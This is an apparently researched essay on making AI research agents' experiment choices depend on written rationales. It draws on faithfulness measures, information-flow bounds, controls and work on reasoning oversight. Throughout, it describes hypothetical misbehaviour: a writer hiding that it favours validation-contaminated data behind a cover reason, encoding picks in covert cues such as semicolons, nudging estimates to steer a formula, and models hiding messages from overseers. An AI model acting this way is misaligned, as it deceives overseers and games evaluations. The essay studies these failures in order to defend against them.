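# Making AI research choices depend on written plans: how faithful the plans become and what research performance it costs

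## What it means to write the reason before making the choice

An AI research agent is a program that proposes experiments, writes the code for them, runs them and reads the results. It is built on a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to produce text piece by piece. Suppose such an agent is trying to improve the training of a small language model and has eight hours left on its one GPU, the chip that does the arithmetic. It is considering three experiments, each of which would take all eight hours. It could lower the learning rate (the size of each training step) near the end of the run, add a collection of web text to the training data, or swap the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the network. The agent has the code, the logs and the scores of all the earlier runs, and it has to pick one experiment.

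Research agents face this choice all the time. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that can propose far more experiments than they have the GPU time to run, so progress depends on which ones are run. Laboratories seem to have kept the larger decisions of this type for people. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment from early 2026 by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which found no evidence that any of four frontier laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Anyone who does hand such decisions to an agent will want to know the reasons for its choices.

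When an agent explains a choice after making it, the explanation may not describe what produced the choice. Suppose the agent picked the web text and, when asked why, answers that the collection covers topics missing from the current data. That could be a good reason, but the model wrote it after making the pick, and nothing in the procedure ties it to whatever produced the pick. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish how convincing an explanation is to people from how accurately it reflects the process behind the output. They point out that a component that learns from human-written explanations to justify a model's decisions will get good at convincing people, but its explanations aren't guaranteed to be accurate.

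Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. But when asked how it got 95, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do sums on its own.

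The same split is likely in an agent whose developers trained it on research outcomes. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, show a model a research goal $g$ and two ideas, $h_A$ and $h_B$, and train it to predict which idea scored higher. In the simplest version the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y \mid g, h_A, h_B),$$

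where $y$ marks the winner. The formula has no term for reasons. A second version does write reasoning before its prediction, but after a warm-up on example reasoning, training favours whatever reasoning leads to the right winner. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes a step further and rewards a model for the ideas it proposes. The model writes out some thinking and then an idea, a system runs the idea, and the reward comes from the score of the run. Thinking that has little to do with the idea earns exactly as much as thinking that produced it.

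Some of the web collections available to the agent with eight hours left happen to contain documents from the validation set, the held-out text it uses to measure its progress. Adding such a collection raises the score regardless of its other effects. An agent rewarded for scores during training could well learn to prefer these collections without ever needing to state that preference.

A *rationale-first design* tries to close the gap by having the reasons written before the choice is made. The *writer*, which is a model or a single call to one, sees all the evidence and writes down reasons, called the *rationale*. The *chooser*, which is another model, call or program, makes the choice using the rationale but not the writer's other information. An *executor*, usually a coding agent, then carries out the experiment. The most familiar text of this kind is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning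 that a language model produces before its answer. That order alone doesn't make the answer depend on the reasoning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a chain of thought needs separate verification before anyone treats it as an account of how the model reached its answer.

### Dependence, sufficiency and completeness

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a rationale reports what actually produced the choice. It has to be a matter of degree because any readable explanation leaves out some of the computation, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no method would meet a strict yes-or-no standard. The term also covers several properties. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

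*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that support their answers with passages from the input, includes two measures that can disagree about the same rationale. Sufficiency measures how far the model's confidence falls when it sees only the chosen passage. Comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when the model sees everything except that passage. Suppose two log files both show web text helping in earlier runs, and the rationale quotes one of them. The model makes the same choice when it sees only that log, so the rationale does well on sufficiency. If the quoted log is deleted, the other one still leads to the same choice, so the rationale does badly on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, because the quoted log is enough to support the choice but isn't necessary for it.

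Let $E$ be the evidence the writer sees, $R$ the rationale and $D$ the choice. In a rationale-first design, all influence should run along the path $E \to R \to D$. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe a prompt, a chain of thought and an answer with the same structure.

*Dependence* means that the choice changes when the content of the rationale changes. To test for it, someone has to rewrite the rationale to support choosing the learning rate and check whether the chooser now picks the learning rate. Reading the original rationale can't show whether the choice depends on it.

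*Sufficiency* means that the rationale contains enough information to make the choice without anything else the writer knew. In the notation of Jia and colleagues, the conditional entropy $H(D \mid R)$ is low, meaning that someone who knows the rationale $R$ has little uncertainty left about the choice $D$. A rationale that praises "the data experiment" is sufficient only when a single candidate concerns data, since otherwise the reader can't tell which one it means.

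*Completeness* means that the rationale states the considerations that led the writer to write it as it did. This can't mean every step of the internal computation. Barez and colleagues ask only for the critical causes, which is a sensible standard here too.

A rationale can have some of these properties without the others. A model that has already settled on web text may write an argument from which any reader could predict the pick, and then pick web text again after someone has reversed the argument. That is sufficiency without dependence. What has happened there is a *bypass*: the choice draws on information that did not pass through the rationale. Formally, the evidence still helps to predict the choice after one knows the rationale, so that $I(E; D \mid R) > 0$, where $I$ is the information that $E$ and $D$ share once $R$ is fixed. (The vocabulary is a nuisance at this point. Jia and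 colleagues use "completeness" for the absence of a bypass and "necessity" for what is here dependence.)

In the case that matters most for research agents, the rationale has dependence and sufficiency but lacks completeness. Suppose the writer finds that the web collection contains validation documents, and wants to run the web-text experiment for that reason. It writes instead that the collection would broaden the range of topics and that the other two candidates would probably bring only small gains. The chooser sees only this rationale and picks the web-text experiment. It would have picked the optimiser if the writer had argued for that. The rationale caused the choice, but it leaves out the validation documents, which were the writer's reason for wanting the experiment.

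Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call this failure the dominant selector. Their example is a film review that mentions Iran and also contains the word "disappointed". The first component of a two-part system classifies the review as negative because of "Iran", then passes on only "disappointed" because that word will lead the second component to the same label. No test of the second component would reveal this, because that component covers only the step from $R$ to $D$. Dependence and sufficiency concern that step, but completeness concerns the step from $E$ to $R$.

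None of the three parts requires the reasons to be good. A rationale can be a faithful record of a bad argument, and such a record is useful to someone debugging an agent.

### Three grades of separation

Designs that put the reason first fall into three grades, based on what they do to keep the choice from bypassing it: order only, withheld evidence and a separate chooser.

With *order only*, a single model writes its reasons and then its pick in one continuous text, with all the evidence in view. This is ordinary chain of thought. It guarantees little beyond the order of the text, since the model may have settled on a candidate before it wrote the first word. Jacovi and Goldberg describe how a system meant to select its grounds and then predict can instead predict first, select grounds to fit that prediction, and predict again. It is well documented that models that can still see the evidence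 sometimes bypass their own reasoning.

With *withheld evidence*, the software gives the finished rationale to a chooser that can't see the code, the logs or the scores. The chooser may be the same model in a fresh call. This guarantees, in a sense that can be stated exactly, that the choice can't bypass the rationale, but only if the software withholds all the evidence. It is easy to reveal too much in the list of candidates. If the list describes each experiment in detail, a capable model can judge the descriptions on its own and ignore the rationale. With bare labels such as A, B and C, the chooser has to rely on the rationale.

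That demands a lot of the writer, because people normally write reasons for readers who share their context, and here the chooser does not. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) contrasts a single model that produces the answer and rationale jointly with a pipeline whose second model sees the rationale and the answer options but not the question. One question in the paper asks what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do, and the human-written rationale is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. That is a fine explanation for someone who has read the question, but the second model has to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" without having seen it.

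A *separate chooser* is a different model or a fixed program, also without access to the writer's evidence. A different model is useful because two calls to the same model share all its habits, so a phrase might convey the pick from one to the other without a human reader noticing. Jacovi and Goldberg call such cases Trojan explanations: the first component encodes its decision in, say, the position of the highlighted words or the number of commas, and the second decodes it. Components trained together can develop such a code. A chooser that never trained alongside the writer is less likely to share one, but it still could.

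Having a fixed program make the choice goes further. The writer might have to state an expected gain and a probability of success for each candidate experiment, and the program would multiply the two and run the candidate with the largest product. Anyone can check that calculation. But the choice then depends only on the numbers. The program would run the same experiment if the written argument were replaced with unrelated text, so a reader still can't assume that the argument is the reason for the choice.

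Using a separate model to make the choice is also not enough if that model sees everything. Foster and colleagues built a separate preference model to pick the next experiment, but it reads the candidates' plans and code along with earlier solutions and their scores. The proposing agent's reasons can therefore influence the choice without being written down.

Even the strictest version lets the writer give a reason other than its real one. A writer that favors the web text for a bad reason can argue for it with a good one, and any chooser will then pick the web text.

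### Binding the choice and binding the execution

A *written plan* is a text that describes what an agent will do, with or without the reasons. Many research agents write plans, and because a plan often controls what the agent does next, it is easy to mistake for a rationale that controls the choice.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses this kind of arrangement. One agent, the Researcher, describes experiments in words and never writes or runs the experiment code. A second agent, the Coder, implements each description and reports back. The description therefore determines what is run, as far as the Coder follows it. But the Researcher chooses the experiment before describing it, with all its earlier results available, and the description need not give any reason for the choice.

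Kanke fixes even more in advance. The agent registers each experiment with a hypothesis and a threshold that the result must pass, and a separate executor sees one registration at a time. This stops anyone from moving the threshold once the result is in. But the executor attempts every registered experiment, so the agent's ranking doesn't affect which ones run.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents that play poker in a simulator. The first question is whether the decision an agent states follows from its own reasoning, and the second is whether the agent then does what it stated. An agent can do perfectly on the second and poorly on the first. If the plan says to add the web collection, train for eight hours and compare validation scores, and the executor does exactly that, a reader knows what happened in the experiment but not why the agent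 didn't choose the learning rate change.

### What a cost in research performance can mean

An agent that sees less may make worse choices. The fair comparison is with the same agent choosing freely, given the same evidence and budget. A shortfall can show up in three places.

It can show up as worse picks, so that the research ends at a lower score for the same budget. Jaffe and Sherburn have a measure that adapts easily, the performance multiplier. For a single run it is

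$$\frac{y - y_{\text{naive}}}{y_{\text{expert}} - y_{\text{naive}}},$$

where $y$ is the run's final score, $y_{\text{naive}}$ that of a deliberately weak solution and $y_{\text{expert}}$ that of the best human attempt. Putting the freely choosing agent in the expert's place would give the fraction of its progress that a rationale-first version keeps. Part of any loss may be a *legibility penalty*, the performance lost because some good decisions are easier to make than to justify in words. An experienced researcher often has a feeling about which run will work and can't say where it comes from, and a model may have many more such feelings. A drop in score doesn't show a legibility penalty by itself, though. The writer may have summarised badly, or the chooser may be a weaker model than the one it replaced.

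The same loss can appear as more compute, because an agent that makes poor picks may still reach the target after more experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn's compute multiplier is the compute the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needs to reach the same score. If the free agent reaches a score in 20 GPU hours and the rationale-first agent needs 25, the rationale-first agent has a multiplier of 0.8 relative to the free agent.

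Each run also costs money for writing the rationale, for the call that reads it and for any retries when the text is insufficient. A compute figure can leave out all of this spending. Jaffe and Sherburn count the hours in which the GPU is busy with experiments but not the text that the Researcher generates, so an agent could write a hundred pages before each experiment without using any of its compute budget. Kanke counts dollars, with the agent's model calls and the running of its experiments in one total. On that measure, a design can pick as well as a free agent, use no extra GPU time and still cost more, because the writer has to spell out at length what the free agent would just act on.

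## A worked example: one model writes the plan, another picks the experiment

In this constructed example, the agent with one GPU from earlier now has 40 hours and eight candidate experiments. The numbers are invented, and nobody has built the agent. It could lower the learning rate, add web text, swap the optimiser, remove duplicate documents from the training data, train on longer passages, use larger batches, make the network deeper or shrink its vocabulary. A rationale-first choice takes four steps.

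1. A program fixes the option list, with one plain line per experiment, such as "add the web-text collection to the training data". The list contains no scores or predictions.
2. The writer receives the list along with the code, the logs and all the earlier scores. It writes a rationale of at most 200 words.
3. The program opens a fresh call to a second model, the chooser, and passes it the rationale and the list. The chooser replies with one letter from A to H.
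4. The executor runs that experiment, and the program files the rationale, the list and the letter.

Let $X$ be all the information the writer has that the chooser doesn't, meaning the evidence $E$ and whatever the writer has inferred from it. $R$ is the rationale, $O$ is the option list, and $Y$ is the letter the chooser returns, which is the choice $D$ above.

### What the separation guarantees

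The design guarantees one thing:

$$p(y \mid x, r, o) = p(y \mid r, o).$$

The right-hand side is the probability that the chooser returns the letter $y$ when it reads the rationale $r$ and the list $o$. The left-hand side is the same probability for someone who also knows $x$, the writer's private knowledge. If the two are always equal, there is no bypass, meaning that someone who has read the rationale and the list can't predict the pick any better by also reading the logs.

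Whether the equation holds depends on the software around the models. It can fail if the chooser has a tool that opens the log directory, or if the program runs both calls in one conversation. Retries can also break it, though less obviously. If the writer sees the letter and can trigger a retry, it can keep doing so until the letter it favours comes up. The final letter then depends on $X$ even though no single call to the chooser did.

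The equation also limits how much of the writer's knowledge can reach the choice. $I(X;R \mid O)$ is the number of bits that the rationale reveals about $X$ to someone who already has the option list, and $I(X;Y \mid O)$ is the number that the letter reveals. One can add up what the rationale and the letter reveal together in either order:

$$I(X;R \mid O) + I(X;Y \mid R,O) = I(X;Y \mid O) + I(X;R \mid Y,O).$$

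The second term on the left is what the letter reveals about $X$ beyond the rationale. The guarantee makes it zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so dropping it leaves

$$I(X;Y \mid O) \le I(X;R \mid O).$$

The choice can't reflect more of the writer's private knowledge than the rationale does, because processing a signal can't add information to it (the data processing inequality). If the writer produces the same boilerplate whatever the logs contain, the rationale contains no information about the logs, so the choice can't reflect them.

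Both quantities take the list as given, so they miss any influence the writer has through the list itself. Suppose the writer also drafts the list and puts its favourite at the top, and the chooser tends to take the top item. The letter then gives no information about $X$ beyond what the list already gave, so $I(X;Y \mid O)$ is zero even though the writer has determined the pick. To prevent this, a program should fix the list and shuffle it.

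A useless chooser can also easily satisfy the guarantee, for example by always answering A. Jia and colleagues make the same point about chains of thought, where uninformative answers trivially meet the no-bypass condition.

### Three bits are enough for a decision made in advance

Picking one of eight options takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, the answers to three yes-or-no questions, so the left-hand side of the inequality cannot exceed 3. A 200-word paragraph can hold hundreds of bits. The inequality still holds if the writer reads the logs, chooses web text, uses three bits to convey that choice and fills the rest of the paragraph with the most presentable argument it can find.

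In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this gap in a system that must answer from its reasoning text with the question removed. The model could work out the answer while reading the question, then write reasoning to match. They think this is unlikely in practice, partly because on hard problems the model can't finish the calculation before it starts writing. That argument is weaker for a research agent, which may have been reasoning for hours before it writes the rationale.

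A human reader may not be able to see the three bits. The writer could vary whether the rationale opens with "The", whether it contains a semicolon and whether it has an even number of sentences, which gives eight combinations, one for each experiment. This would be a Trojan explanation, a code that components can develop when they are trained together. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined a system called L2X, in which one network selects the important pixels of a handwritten digit and a second network names the digit from that selection. When L2X could select only one pixel, it still named 96% of the digits correctly. One pixel is not enough for a person to identify a digit. The first network had recognised the digit and used the pixel's position to pass on the answer.

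Limiting the length of the rationale doesn't prevent this. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the answer, and there are at least as many features as possible answers, then jointly trained systems that are penalized for each selected feature do best by selecting at most one. The penalty is meant to keep explanations short, but it leads the system to encode the answer in its choice of feature. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives an even simpler scheme for text with two possible labels, in which the selecting model picks the first word of the document for one label and the last word for the other. According to the same paper, the problem gets worse when the selecting model predicts the label before it selects anything, because it then only has to encode a label it already has.

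Jethani and colleagues also describe an omission that needs no code. In their medical example, a blood test for troponin, a marker of heart injury, determines which scan matters for a patient with chest pain. The heart scan matters if troponin is abnormal, and the chest X-ray matters if it is normal. A jointly trained system can learn to present the right scan as its explanation and leave out the troponin, although the troponin mattered for every patient. A writer could do the same with experiments. It might check whether the loss was still falling at the end of the last run, then argue from the training curves if it was and from the data if it wasn't. Everything in the rationale would be true and relevant, but the rationale would never mention the check.

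### Testing whether the choice depends on the text

The guarantee rules out a bypass, but it doesn't ensure that the chooser uses the rationale. A chooser that judges the options from the list alone also satisfies the guarantee, because $p(y \mid r,o)$ may be the same for every $r$.

Two controls can detect it. The agent makes 100 decisions, and each time the writer records the option it argued for where the chooser can't see it. In the no-rationale control, the chooser gets only the list of experiments. In the swapped-rationale control, it gets a rationale that the writer produced from the same evidence after being told to argue for a different option, drawn at random from the other seven. A rationale taken from another decision would work less well because it might discuss experiments that aren't on the list. Four invented choosers might score as follows.

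| Chooser | Picks the writer's option, with the rationale | Picks the writer's option, no rationale | Picks the writer's option, after the swap | Picks the newly argued option, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the text | 92 | 14 | 3 | 88 |
| Follows its own view | 71 | 69 | 68 | 6 |
| Uses both | 90 | 62 | 35 | 54 |
| Can't tell which option the text means | 17 | 13 | 14 | 12 |

Random picking would give about 12 or 13 in every column. The chooser that follows the text drops almost to that level without a rationale and changes its pick when the argument changes, so its choices depend on the text. The chooser that can't tell which option the text means stays near chance in every column. Its rationales aren't sufficient, and someone would have to read them to find out why.

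The chooser that follows its own view is the worrying case, because it agrees with the writer in 71 decisions out of 100 with the rationales and almost as often without them. Anyone who saw only the first column would think the rationales were working. Comparing the totals can also mislead, since the rationale might have moved 20 picks towards the writer's option and 18 away from it, so it is better to compare the picks decision by decision. With only 100 decisions, a count near 70 also has a standard error of about 5.

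The no-rationale control underestimates how much the chooser that uses both the rationale and its own view depends on the rationale. Removing the rationale reduces the number of agreements by 28, which suggests that the text matters in about a quarter of decisions. But the swap moves 54 picks to the newly argued option. The control gives a lower figure because when the rationale and the chooser's own view favor the same option, the chooser still picks that option after the rationale is removed.

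Jia and colleagues found that a removal test of this type disagreed with another measure of faithfulness. They compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. The first model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 89.4% of the time and the second 54.3%, which makes the first more faithful by that measure. But blocking access to the chain of thought shifted the first model's answers less. Their models could still see the question, so the result doesn't apply directly here, but it is a good reason to run the swap as well.

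There is evidence that language models behave like the chooser that follows its own view. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the outputs of a text classifier, such as which profession it assigns to a biography. The models could study worked examples with explanations, then predicted new cases without explanations. The classifier was wrong on half the test cases, so always giving the true label would score 0.5. With only the task description and class names, the models scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Explanations slightly improved the scores of three of the four models. In one comparison, the average score was 0.712 whether the "dentist" class was described misleadingly (professors and scholarship) or aptly (dentistry and teeth). Explicitly telling the models to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

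The explanations helped most on hard classifications, such as telling anger from annoyance. Similarly, whether a research chooser would rely on the rationale may depend on how obvious the best option looks without it. Poché and colleagues recommend testing on extra cases where the classifier errs. The equivalent here would be testing on extra decisions where the writer and an unaided chooser disagree.

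Even strong results on both controls don't show that the chooser follows the argument, because a chooser that reads the pick from a code in the semicolons would produce the same numbers. Rewording the rationale before the chooser reads it would break that code. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, offer a finer measure. They identify which earlier steps of a chain of thought are needed to justify the answer, then measure how much the answer also depends on the remaining steps. Here, with $S$ for the supporting sentences of the rationale and $R \setminus S$ for the others, this extra dependence is $I(Y; R \setminus S \mid S, O)$. It is above zero if the pick changes with a sentence that gives no reason for it. In their experiments, the extra dependence was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether answers were correct, so a good record of picks wouldn't show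 how large it is.

### Four variants of the design

How much the rationale constrains the choice depends on what the writer may put in it and when. With a *named pick*, the writer names an experiment and explains why it chose it. With *relabelled options*, it gives only evidence and criteria, and a program shuffles and relabels the list of experiments before the chooser sees it. With *criteria first*, it states its criteria before seeing any of the experiments. With a *fixed formula*, it gives a probability, a value and a cost for each experiment, and a program calculates the pick from them.

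| Possible failure | Named pick | Relabelled options | Criteria first | Fixed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The writer sends the pick as a letter or position | possible | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| The writer fits the reasons to a pick it has already made | possible | possible | ruled out, if it can't guess the options | possible, through the numbers |
| The chooser follows its own view of the options | possible | possible | possible | ruled out |
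| The writer leaves out a consideration that moved it | possible | possible | possible | possible |

**Named pick.** If the rationale begins "Run experiment C", the chooser can stop reading there. One can test this by keeping the name and swapping the reasons. If the pick stays at C every time, the reasons have no effect. It would be hard to stop writers from giving the answer away just by asking them not to, because people do it constantly. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) estimates that human-written explanations reveal the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. The paper doesn't treat this as a fault in an explanation, and for the chooser it even helps with sufficiency, but it makes the benefit of the reasons hard to measure. The paper therefore calculates how much explanations improve predictions separately for those that give the answer away and those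 that don't, then averages the two results.

**Relabelled options.** Once the program has shuffled the list, the chooser can't tell which option the writer meant by "C" or "the third one", so the writer has to describe what a good experiment would look like. But the description can be so narrow that only one candidate fits. If only one option adds web text, "the current data lacks recent material from varied public sources" identifies it as well as a name would. Poché and colleagues show how well this works. They replaced the class names with labels such as Class_1 and added a deliberately empty explanation method that just named the original class. It beat every other concept-based method they tested. They add that hiding class names inside the explanations wouldn't fully fix this, because a synonym could still identify the class.

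Relabelling the options also means that the chooser must see a description of each one, not just its letter. It needs the descriptions to match the rationale to an option, but they also let it form its own view of the options.

The writer sets its criteria without seeing the candidate experiments, so it can't fit them to one of the candidates. Uhlmann and Cohen's *Constructed Criteria* (2005) tested this on people assessing male and female applicants for gender-stereotyped jobs. Participants rated the two applicants' strengths similarly, but shifted their idea of what the job required towards whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred gender had. The discrimination disappeared when they committed to criteria before learning the applicants' gender.

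*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a procedure that a language model could follow here, although the paper uses it to judge answers to prompts. One call reads only the prompt, sketches what a strong answer must cover, lists likely failures and writes four to seven questions that a judge can check independently. Another call scores the candidates on those questions. In the research example, the first call would read the logs but not the proposals, and it couldn't be a call that had written the proposals. Even then, if it found validation documents in a web collection, it might predict that someone will propose adding the collection and request "new sources of text".

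Writing criteria before seeing the candidates can also make the judgments worse. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model judged which of two answers people would prefer. It scored 86.2 and 75.5 on two benchmarks when it wrote its criteria from the question alone, 88.9 and 80.6 when it could also see both answers, and 90.7 and 82.3 when it first listed the differences between them. These are judgments of text, so the loss for research choices could be larger or smaller. The likely cause is that it is hard to know which criteria matter before seeing how the candidates differ, which is also true of research choices.

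**Fixed formula.** In the last variant, a formula makes the choice instead of a language model (a solver that runs the rationale as code would be similarly strict). *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) does this for farming and investment decisions. A language model lists the unknown factors and rates the possible values of each from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and a lookup table turns the ratings into numbers. The model then ranks possible outcomes, the system uses the ranking to estimate each outcome's value, and a formula picks the action with the highest expected value. Its decisions were up to 40% more accurate than those from other ways of prompting the same models, so fixing the rule needn't hurt performance.

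A language model given the same numbers and the same rule might not apply the rule. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that models' actions don't necessarily follow from their stated probabilities and the decision rule in the prompt. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured a related gap on simplified medical diagnoses. They asked models for the probability of a condition in one call and for an action in another, then checked whether the action helped predict the true diagnosis beyond what the stated probability already predicted. It did, so the models had useful information that their stated probabilities left out. A formula that chose actions from those probabilities would lose that information. The gap was small for the strongest models, which suggests that the loss would be small for them too, at least on tasks like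 these.

In the research example, let $p$ be the stated probability that an experiment succeeds, $v$ the gain in points on the validation score if it does, and $c$ the cost in GPU hours. The program charges 0.05 points per hour and picks the largest value of $pv - 0.05c$. For three of the eight candidates the calculation looks like this:

| Experiment | $p$ | $v$ | $c$ | $pv - 0.05c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
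| Lower the learning rate | 0.60 | 2.0 | 8 | 1.20 − 0.40 = 0.80 |
| Add web text | 0.50 | 3.0 | 12 | 1.50 − 0.60 = 0.90 |
| Swap the optimiser | 0.20 | 5.0 | 10 | 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 |

If the other five score lower, the program runs the web-text experiment. Lowering only the estimated probability that web text succeeds, from 0.50 to 0.45, reduces that experiment's score to 1.35 − 0.60 = 0.75, and the program lowers the learning rate instead. The choice changes at a probability of about 0.47.

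A writer that has already settled on web text therefore only needs to raise one estimate from 0.45 to 0.50, a change nobody could object to in a single decision. Comparing stated probabilities with results over many experiments could reveal such a shift, but it would take about 400 experiments for a gap of that size to reach two standard errors, and the program has results only for the experiments it ran. For the contaminated web collection, the comparison wouldn't help even with unlimited data. The validation documents really do raise the score, so a writer that raised its estimate because of them would be well calibrated.

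## The 2022 proposal to make models reason aloud, and the objection that reasons are costly to state

In August 2022 Tamera Lanham, an engineer who had moved into AI safety research, posted *Externalized reasoning oversight*, a proposal to force a language model to think out loud and then use the reasoning to supervise it. Researchers had recently found that models solve more logic and mathematics problems when a prompt makes them work step by step, and Lanham wanted to use the same technique for safety. Someone who reads a model's reasoning might see it working out how to deceive people or gain power before it acts, while someone who checks only its outputs has to wait for a bad one.

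The proposal is about language models in general and doesn't discuss choosing experiments. But like a rationale-first design, it relies on the model's decisions depending on the text it writes. The phrase "legibility penalty" comes from the comments beneath the proposal.

### Three conditions

The plan can work only if researchers can test whether a model's reasoning is authentic and build models that pass the test, and if an overseer then reads the reasoning and acts on it.

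Lanham defined "authentic" loosely, as whatever it takes to trust that any reasoning that people would disapprove of can't go undetected. That requires both dependence and completeness, because an overseer learns little from text that the model ignores or that omits the objectionable part. Her tests would rely on experimenters being able to rewrite the reasoning as well as read it. She said the tests she had so far gave only qualitative evidence and were far from foolproof, even in combination. She kept them off the public page, behind a link that readers had to edit by hand, so that web scrapers wouldn't collect them as training data for later models.

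She had two ideas for making a model depend on its text. One was to give it fewer layers. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes each piece of text through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how many steps of computation it can do in sequence before it writes something. A shallower network reaches that limit sooner, so more of a long calculation has to go through the text. But the model will be worse if the written steps don't make up for the lost depth. The limit also affects only long calculations. Picking one of three experiments may not need many steps, so even a shallow network could choose the web text before writing a word.

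Researchers are still interested in depth. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a 2026 Google DeepMind paper to estimate how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting it into words. The aim is for AI companies to disclose how much hidden reasoning their newer architectures allow.

Lanham's other idea is an adversary, a second network that reads the model's internal state partway through the reasoning and tries to predict the final answer. Training rewards the model when the adversary fails. She gives no formula, but one way to write the objective is

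$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \log q_\phi(a \mid h_t).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss of the model $\theta$, $h_t$ is its internal state after $t$ steps of reasoning, and $a$ is its final answer. The adversary $\phi$ assigns that answer the probability $q_\phi(a \mid h_t)$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the adversary's success counts against the model. If a research agent has settled on web text before it starts writing, the adversary may be able to detect this from $h_1$, and the agent then incurs a penalty. But the agent could also avoid the penalty by storing its decision in a form that the adversary can't decode. Lanham calls the method far from a complete solution.

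Automated tools could oversee a deployed model by scanning its reasoning and blocking an action before it happens. Developers could also train the model on people's approval of its reasoning, but Lanham warned that this might teach it to obscure its reasoning or hide messages in it. She also wanted authentic reasoners to be reasonably competitive with mainstream models, so they could be a safe alternative.

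One commenter argued that reading the reasoning would miss most of the danger even if everything else worked. People usually drive species to extinction as a side effect of something else, such as spraying DDT or clearing a forest. An AI system carrying out a huge project could likewise harm people without reasoning about them, so the overseer would have to predict the consequences of a complicated plan without help from the system's reasoning. Requiring the reasoning to cover whether the plan will kill people would address only one of countless possible harms, and nobody will think of all the right questions to include.

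Lanham answered that she was trying to catch reasoning that people would disapprove of, and that other dangers would remain even if she succeeded. Someone in the thread suggested having several differently trained models look for side effects. The commenter replied that asking an AI which questions to ask is much the same as asking it what to do, which is the original problem.

I think the objection is correct as far as it goes, and it applies to research agents too.

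Suppose the web collection contains validation documents and the agent never discovers them. It picks the web text because the current data lacks recent material, and says so in its rationale. The rationale is complete, because the validation documents played no part in the choice, but the score still rises because the model has trained on them. A reader will catch this only if they think to check whether the new data overlaps with the validation set.

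### Splitting the question into separate steps

Ought, a research organisation building tools for supervising language models step by step, replied that it was betting on a similar approach. It wanted reasoning that was legible, complete and actually led to the conclusion, with results at least as good as those of end-to-end systems, which developers train on final results alone. Lanham had left open whether to train the whole reasoning process on final results alone. Ought avoided doing so and relied on *factored cognition*, which breaks the reasoning into steps that don't share the larger context.

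In the research example, one call to a model might receive the log of the last run and be asked whether the loss was still falling at the end. Another might receive a summary of the training data and be asked which topics are missing. A final call would pick an experiment from their answers. The call that reads the log isn't given the information that web text is under consideration, so that option can't bias its answer. The split is meant to enforce completeness, because a consideration can affect the choice only if it appears in one of the questions or answers, all of which are recorded. It is also meant to enforce causal responsibility, because the final call has only those answers to work from.

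The weak point is the call that writes the questions. Its input must include the whole problem, and its choice of questions can favour the web text. If the input mentions the validation documents but none of the questions cover overlap, the record won't reveal the bias, even though every question is sensible and every answer is true.

Ought's own experiments mostly avoided this by having a person design the steps. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), which deals with questions about science, a developer starts with a simple breakdown of the task, compares the results with known good answers and refines the steps that fail. The model only occasionally chooses how to split the task. Splitting the work mostly improved performance, by helping the model use long texts.

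Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, also got better results from a strict separation. One model is given the question and selects statements from a supplied text, citing them by sentence number so that it can't invent any. A second model draws a conclusion from those statements without being given the question, which keeps it from skipping the reasoning and answering directly. The system answered 88.1% of a set of logic problems and 78.1% of a set of school science questions correctly, beating models that wrote out a proof and an answer in one go. But the supplied text always contained the facts needed, and the training data included correct proofs, which nobody has for decisions about which experiment to run next.

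### The 2023 experiment

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, including Lanham, measured the benefits and drawbacks of the separation in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). They tested a single model, with the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections, such as whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore.

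The baseline was ordinary chain of thought. With *chain-of-thought decomposition*, the model writes smaller questions and answers them in one continuous text. With *factored decomposition*, the model answers each smaller question in a separate call, without seeing the original question. It gives 1996 for The Shins in one call and 2004 for Paramore in another. In a final call, it receives the original question with these answers and picks an option.

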